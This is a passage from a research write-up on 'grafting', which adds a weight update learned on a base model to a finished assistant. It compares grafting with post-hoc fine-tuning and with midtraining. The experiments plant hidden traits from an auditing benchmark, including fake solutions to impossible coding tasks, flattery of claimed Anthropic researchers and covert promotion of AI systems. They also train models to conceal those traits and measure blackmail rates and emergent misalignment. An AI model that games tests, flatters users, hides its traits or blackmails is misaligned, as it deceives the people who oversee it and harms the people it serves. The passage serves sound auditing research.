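2. Subtract the original base weights from the new ones. The difference, $\Delta$, is the update. With LoRA this step is unnecessary, because the added weights already hold the update separately.
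3. Add $\Delta$ to the weights of the finished assistant. Researchers can first multiply it by a strength $\alpha$, which is normally 1.

Writing $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and $\theta_{\text{post}}$ for the weights of the two checkpoints, the grafted model is

$$\theta_{\text{post}} + \Delta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta + (\theta_{\text{post}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The right-hand side follows the order of early insertion, with the base model first, then the update from the documents, then everything that post-training changed. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.53 in the assistant, and training the base model on the documents moves it to 0.48. The grafted model's weight is then 0.53 − 0.02 = 0.51.

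The equation is always true, but it doesn't guarantee that real midtraining would produce the same weights. Let $P(\theta)$ be the change that post-training makes when it starts from weights $\theta$. The two models differ by

$$\theta_{\text{midtrained}} - \theta_{\text{grafted}} = P(\theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta) - P(\theta_{\text{base}})$$

Grafting assumes that this difference is negligible, meaning that the two updates do not interact. This is plausible if the documents are about baking cakes and the post-training data hardly mention baking, but less so if post-training rewards or punishes the inserted behaviour.

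### Task vectors and Chat Vector

Adding weight updates together is an older idea. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call the difference between a model's fine-tuned and pretrained weights a task vector. They added pairs of task vectors to an image-recognition model, and the combined models kept 98.9 percent of the accuracy of models fine-tuned for each task separately. The vectors for different tasks were nearly at right angles, which may be why they interfered so little with each other.

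Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, came closer to grafting. They subtracted the weights of Llama 2 from those of its chat version and added the difference to a copy of Llama 2 that had been further pretrained on Traditional Chinese. This is the same sum as in grafting, with the terms in another order. The result followed Chinese instructions better than a copy fine-tuned on Chinese examples (7.0 against 6.1 out of 10), although fine-tuning did better with another Chinese model. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) reports that moving post-training updates from one version of a model to the next often works about as well as fine-tuning the new version. According to *GIFT* (2026), an earlier method, Shadow-FT, learned updates on the base model and moved them to the assistant. These methods were meant to improve a model's abilities, whereas grafting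 is meant to change its beliefs and behaviour.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, give a condition under which such sums work. For two updates $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and inputs $x$ that belong to the first task, it requires

$$f(x;\, \theta_0 + \alpha_1\tau_1 + \alpha_2\tau_2) = f(x;\, \theta_0 + \alpha_1\tau_1)$$

where $f$ is the model's output and $\theta_0$ its pretrained weights. The second update must make no difference to the first task, and vice versa. In their image models this held approximately for small updates, but the tasks interfered with each other when both strengths rose above 1.

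This condition is about how a finished model behaves, but grafting depends on an assumption about what post-training would have done. A grafted model can therefore show the trait and keep its other abilities while still being a poor imitation of a midtrained one.

### Four hidden traits in two models

In October 2026, Nutter and colleagues published tests of grafting on Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B with four AuditBench traits. The traits were putting animal welfare first, praising the ideas of anyone who claims to do safety research at Anthropic, faking solutions to impossible programming tasks, and subtly promoting AI systems. Each trait had about 40,000 documents. The table gives averages over the four traits, on scales of 0 to 100. Reality drift appears as lower separation between real and made-up entities.

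| Measure | Qwen, untouched | Qwen, post-hoc | Qwen, grafted | Llama, untouched | Llama, post-hoc | Llama, grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of the trait | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 | 27.2 | 74.6 | 42.5 |
| Belief in the planted entities | 25.1 | 95.1 | 98.1 | 38.5 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| Separation of real and made-up | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
| Preference coherence | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
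| General abilities | 80.7 | 75.1 | 77.6 | 78.6 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

Grafting avoided about two thirds of the reality drift in Qwen and more than three quarters in Llama. Its advantage was even larger when the Qwen models answered freely and another model judged the replies, with a separation of about 87 for the grafted models and 40 for the post-hoc ones. Truth probes also showed an advantage for grafting. Grafting helped Qwen's general abilities a little and Llama's hardly at all.

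The grafted Llama models treated the planted entities as real but showed the traits much less strongly than the post-hoc models, scoring 32 points lower. Two traits account for most of the difference. A judge rated 93.5 percent of the post-hoc model's responses to supposed Anthropic researchers as noticeably different from an ordinary assistant's, compared with only 17.5 percent of the grafted model's. For animal welfare, the figures were 80.5 and 20 percent.

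Two other experiments suggest that a weaker trait is not the main reason the grafted models were damaged less. In one Qwen experiment, a grafted model trained on the documents four times showed the praise trait much more strongly than a post-hoc model trained on them once (84 against 50), but it still separated real from made-up entities better (62 against 34). In the experiment with five false facts, Nutter and colleagues matched the strength of the beliefs, and the grafted models still scored higher than the post-hoc ones on separation (80.5 against 60.3) and preference coherence (60 against 33).

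However, later training can remove the advantage. AuditBench teaches models to conceal their traits in two ways. With the first method, which uses both good and bad examples, Llama's deficit in expression shrank from 32 points to 2, and the grafted models kept much of their advantage in separation. With the second, which uses only good examples, separation was about 50 in both kinds of Llama model, and 60 against 56 in Qwen. The second method also reduced Qwen's belief in the planted entities to about 34 percent, regardless of how the researchers had inserted them.

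The largest test used the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash and only the animal-welfare trait. Grafting raised expression from 39 to 54, slightly more than post-hoc insertion did (50). It also reduced preference coherence less (from 68 to 63, compared with 57 for post-hoc insertion) and separation less (from 84 to 80, compared with 77). Post-hoc insertion caused little drift in this model, so grafting had little to prevent. With both methods, belief in the invented entities reached about 75 percent, lower than in the smaller models. Nutter and colleagues attribute this to training settings they had not tuned for a model of this size. With one trait and one seed, the test shows that grafting can work in a large model but gives little idea of how much it usually helps.

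Nutter and colleagues did not report whether grafted traits are harder to find with steering or activation oracles, as some traits learned by distillation are.

### A simpler remedy: tagging the documents

A researcher without access to a base model can instead tag the synthetic documents, so that the model associates their content with the tag. This reduces reality drift but also weakens the trait. The next table compares tagging with grafting in Qwen3-14B, with results averaged over the four traits.

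| Method | Expression | Separation of real and made-up |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | 61 | 31 |
| Post-hoc with tags | 49 | 60 |
| Post-hoc with tags, strength 1.5 | 67 | 19 |
| Grafted | 54 | 70 |
| Grafted with tags | 44 | 82 |
| Grafted with tags, strength 1.5 | 67 | 56 |

Grafting without tags did better on both measures than post-hoc insertion with tags. Combining grafting with tags gave the least drift and the weakest expression. Nutter and colleagues then multiplied the tagged updates by 1.5 to restore the traits. Average expression was then the same in the post-hoc and grafted models, but the post-hoc models had lost most of their separation, while the grafted models kept a good deal of theirs.

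The averages combine very different results for individual traits. With tags, the post-hoc model's tendency to praise supposed Anthropic researchers fell from 41 to 12, but its concern for animals fell only from 77 to 68. Perhaps a behaviour that depends on a particular kind of user is easier to confine to tagged text. Some researchers leave the tag out because they want the model to act on what they planted, but tagging may be good enough for a fact the model only needs to recall when asked.

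### Where the boundary lies

Grafting might work because moving an update to another checkpoint softens its effects, or because training on documents works better on a base model. Nutter and colleagues distinguished between these explanations using the public checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B. The model has two post-trained branches: Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which reasons in writing first. They trained animal-welfare updates on the base model and on three checkpoints in each branch, taken after instruction tuning, after preference training and at the end of post-training. They then added every update to every checkpoint of its branch.

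The table shows the results for the two finished assistants.

| Measure | Assistant | No update | Update learned on the base model | Updates learned after instruction tuning or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference coherence | Instruct | 61 | 63 | 32–44 |
| Preference coherence | Think | 33 | 35 | 18–22 |
| Separation of real and made-up | Instruct | 72 | 70 | 42–49 |
| Separation of real and made-up | Think | 35 | 32 | 18–20 |

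The update learned on the base model left preferences and unrelated beliefs almost intact at every later checkpoint. All the other updates did substantial damage, including those learned straight after instruction tuning and moved to a later checkpoint, so moving an update does not by itself protect the model. The damage seems to depend on whether the update is learned before instruction tuning, rather than before the end of post-training. A researcher who trains on documents just before preference training may therefore gain little over waiting until the end, unless the remaining stages repair the damage.

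One likely reason is the format of the text. A base model already continues documents of all kinds, so it can lower its loss on the synthetic ones mainly by learning their content. An assistant has been trained to answer users, and training it on raw documents may also undo some of that training. The experiment included only one checkpoint from before instruction tuning, so it doesn't show whether inserting the documents earlier would help more.

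The grafted models also learned less of what the documents were meant to teach. In the finished Instruct model, belief in the planted entities rose from 24 to only 48 percent, compared with 93 percent after post-hoc insertion. In free-form answers, a judge found that the grafted model never expressed belief in those entities, while the post-hoc model did so 90 percent of the time. The trait was also weaker in the grafted model (42, against 57 in the post-hoc model). The insertion only partly worked, which may explain some of the preserved coherence.

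The Think branch is a fairer comparison in one respect, because expression was nearly equal there (51 against 55) and the grafted model still stayed coherent. But in free answers the grafted model showed belief in the planted entities only 10 percent of the time, against 100 percent for the post-hoc model. The separation scores in this branch are also less reliable, since even the untouched model gave real entities only a 77 percent chance of being real. The OLMo series is good evidence that training an assistant on raw documents damages it, but weaker evidence that grafting can plant a firm belief without that damage.

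### Comparison with a midtrained model

Nutter and colleagues also added a grafted version to their Qwen3-14B midtraining experiment. Half of the midtraining text was ordinary web text, which teaches the model things unrelated to the trait. To remove the effect of that text, they subtracted the weights of the control's base model, which had trained only on web text, from those of the midtrained base model, then added the difference to the finished control. This "anchored" graft requires an extra training run but better isolates the effect of the synthetic documents.

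| Measure | Midtrained | Grafted | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that unrelated made-up entities are real | 5 points above control | 50% | 61% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 92% | 65% | 3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74% | 64% | 54% |
| Harmless requests refused | 7% | 32% | 47% |
| Preference coherence | 16 | 14 | 11 |
| Expression of the animal-welfare trait | 46 | 72 | 66 |

The grafted model falls between the other two on every measure of damage in the table. It avoided most of the collapse in mathematics but only about a third of the reality drift, a smaller share than in the official Qwen assistant. It also refused far more harmless requests than the midtrained model.

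The control scored 29 on expression. Grafting raised this by about 44 points, and midtraining by only 17. A researcher who used the graft to predict the effect of midtraining would have overestimated it by more than a factor of two.

### Skipping the erosion

The discrepancy is larger in the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron models. Cho and colleagues had midtrained one of them on constitutional documents, which reduced blackmail, but much of that reduction disappeared during post-training. Nutter and colleagues took the difference between the midtrained model and its control before instruction tuning, then added it to the instruction-tuned control.

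| Stage | Control | Midtrained | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| After instruction tuning | 37% | 31.5% | 1.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 32.5% | 0.2% |

The grafted model blackmailed about as rarely as the midtrained model had before instruction tuning. Grafting correctly predicted that the documents would reduce blackmail, but it predicted a reduction of about 36 points after instruction tuning, when the actual reduction was 5.5. The prediction was too high because post-training changed the midtrained model in ways that worked against the documents. Grafting assumes there is no such interaction, and its update is learned separately on the base model, so it never goes through post-training.

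This could mislead a developer choosing between sets of documents, because the set with the strongest effect in a graft might also be the one that post-training erodes most. Nutter and colleagues therefore recommend using grafting to see the direction of an effect before midtraining, not to replace midtraining.

The lack of erosion is an advantage for a developer who wants the effect itself. The grafted model also scored slightly higher than the midtrained one on a combined measure of other alignment tests (98 against 94). But some damage remained. The grafted model's preference coherence was 54, compared with 57 for the midtrained model and 62 for the control, and its belief in made-up entities was about 6 points higher than that of the other two models.

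The same problem should affect any later training that depends on what the model already does. If a model has learned to cheat on programming tests, reinforcement learning can penalise it for cheating. A model that never cheats is never penalised for it, so its post-training update contains little that would suppress cheating. Adding a cheating update to this second model afterwards therefore gives little evidence about whether the habit would have survived post-training.

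### Conversations need a stronger update

Grafting works less smoothly with example conversations than with documents. Nutter and colleagues tested it on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful advice starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They trained the Qwen3-14B base model on conversations in the assistant's chat format that contained bad medical or financial advice, then added the resulting update to the finished assistant.

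At normal strength, the grafted models gave almost no misaligned answers (0.13 percent after medical advice and none after financial), whereas ordinary fine-tuning of the assistant produced 15 and 17 percent. Insufficient training does not explain the low rates, because the grafted update was slightly larger than the one from ordinary fine-tuning, and training three times as long made no difference. The medical graft reached 15.8 percent at three times normal strength, and the financial graft reached 12.2 percent at 2.5 times, with most answers still coherent. By contrast, raising the strength of the ordinarily fine-tuned medical model by only a quarter made it much less coherent.

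Nutter and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the base weights they used to learn the update and the assistant's weights they added it to, and they saw the problem only with conversational data. Raising the strength doesn't always help. With the false facts, stronger updates quickly broke both the grafted and the post-hoc models, much as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' results on strengths above 1 would suggest. A graft that fails at normal strength is therefore poor evidence that early insertion would fail. If a researcher raises the strength until the behaviour appears, the graft no longer predicts how often a model trained in the real order would show it.
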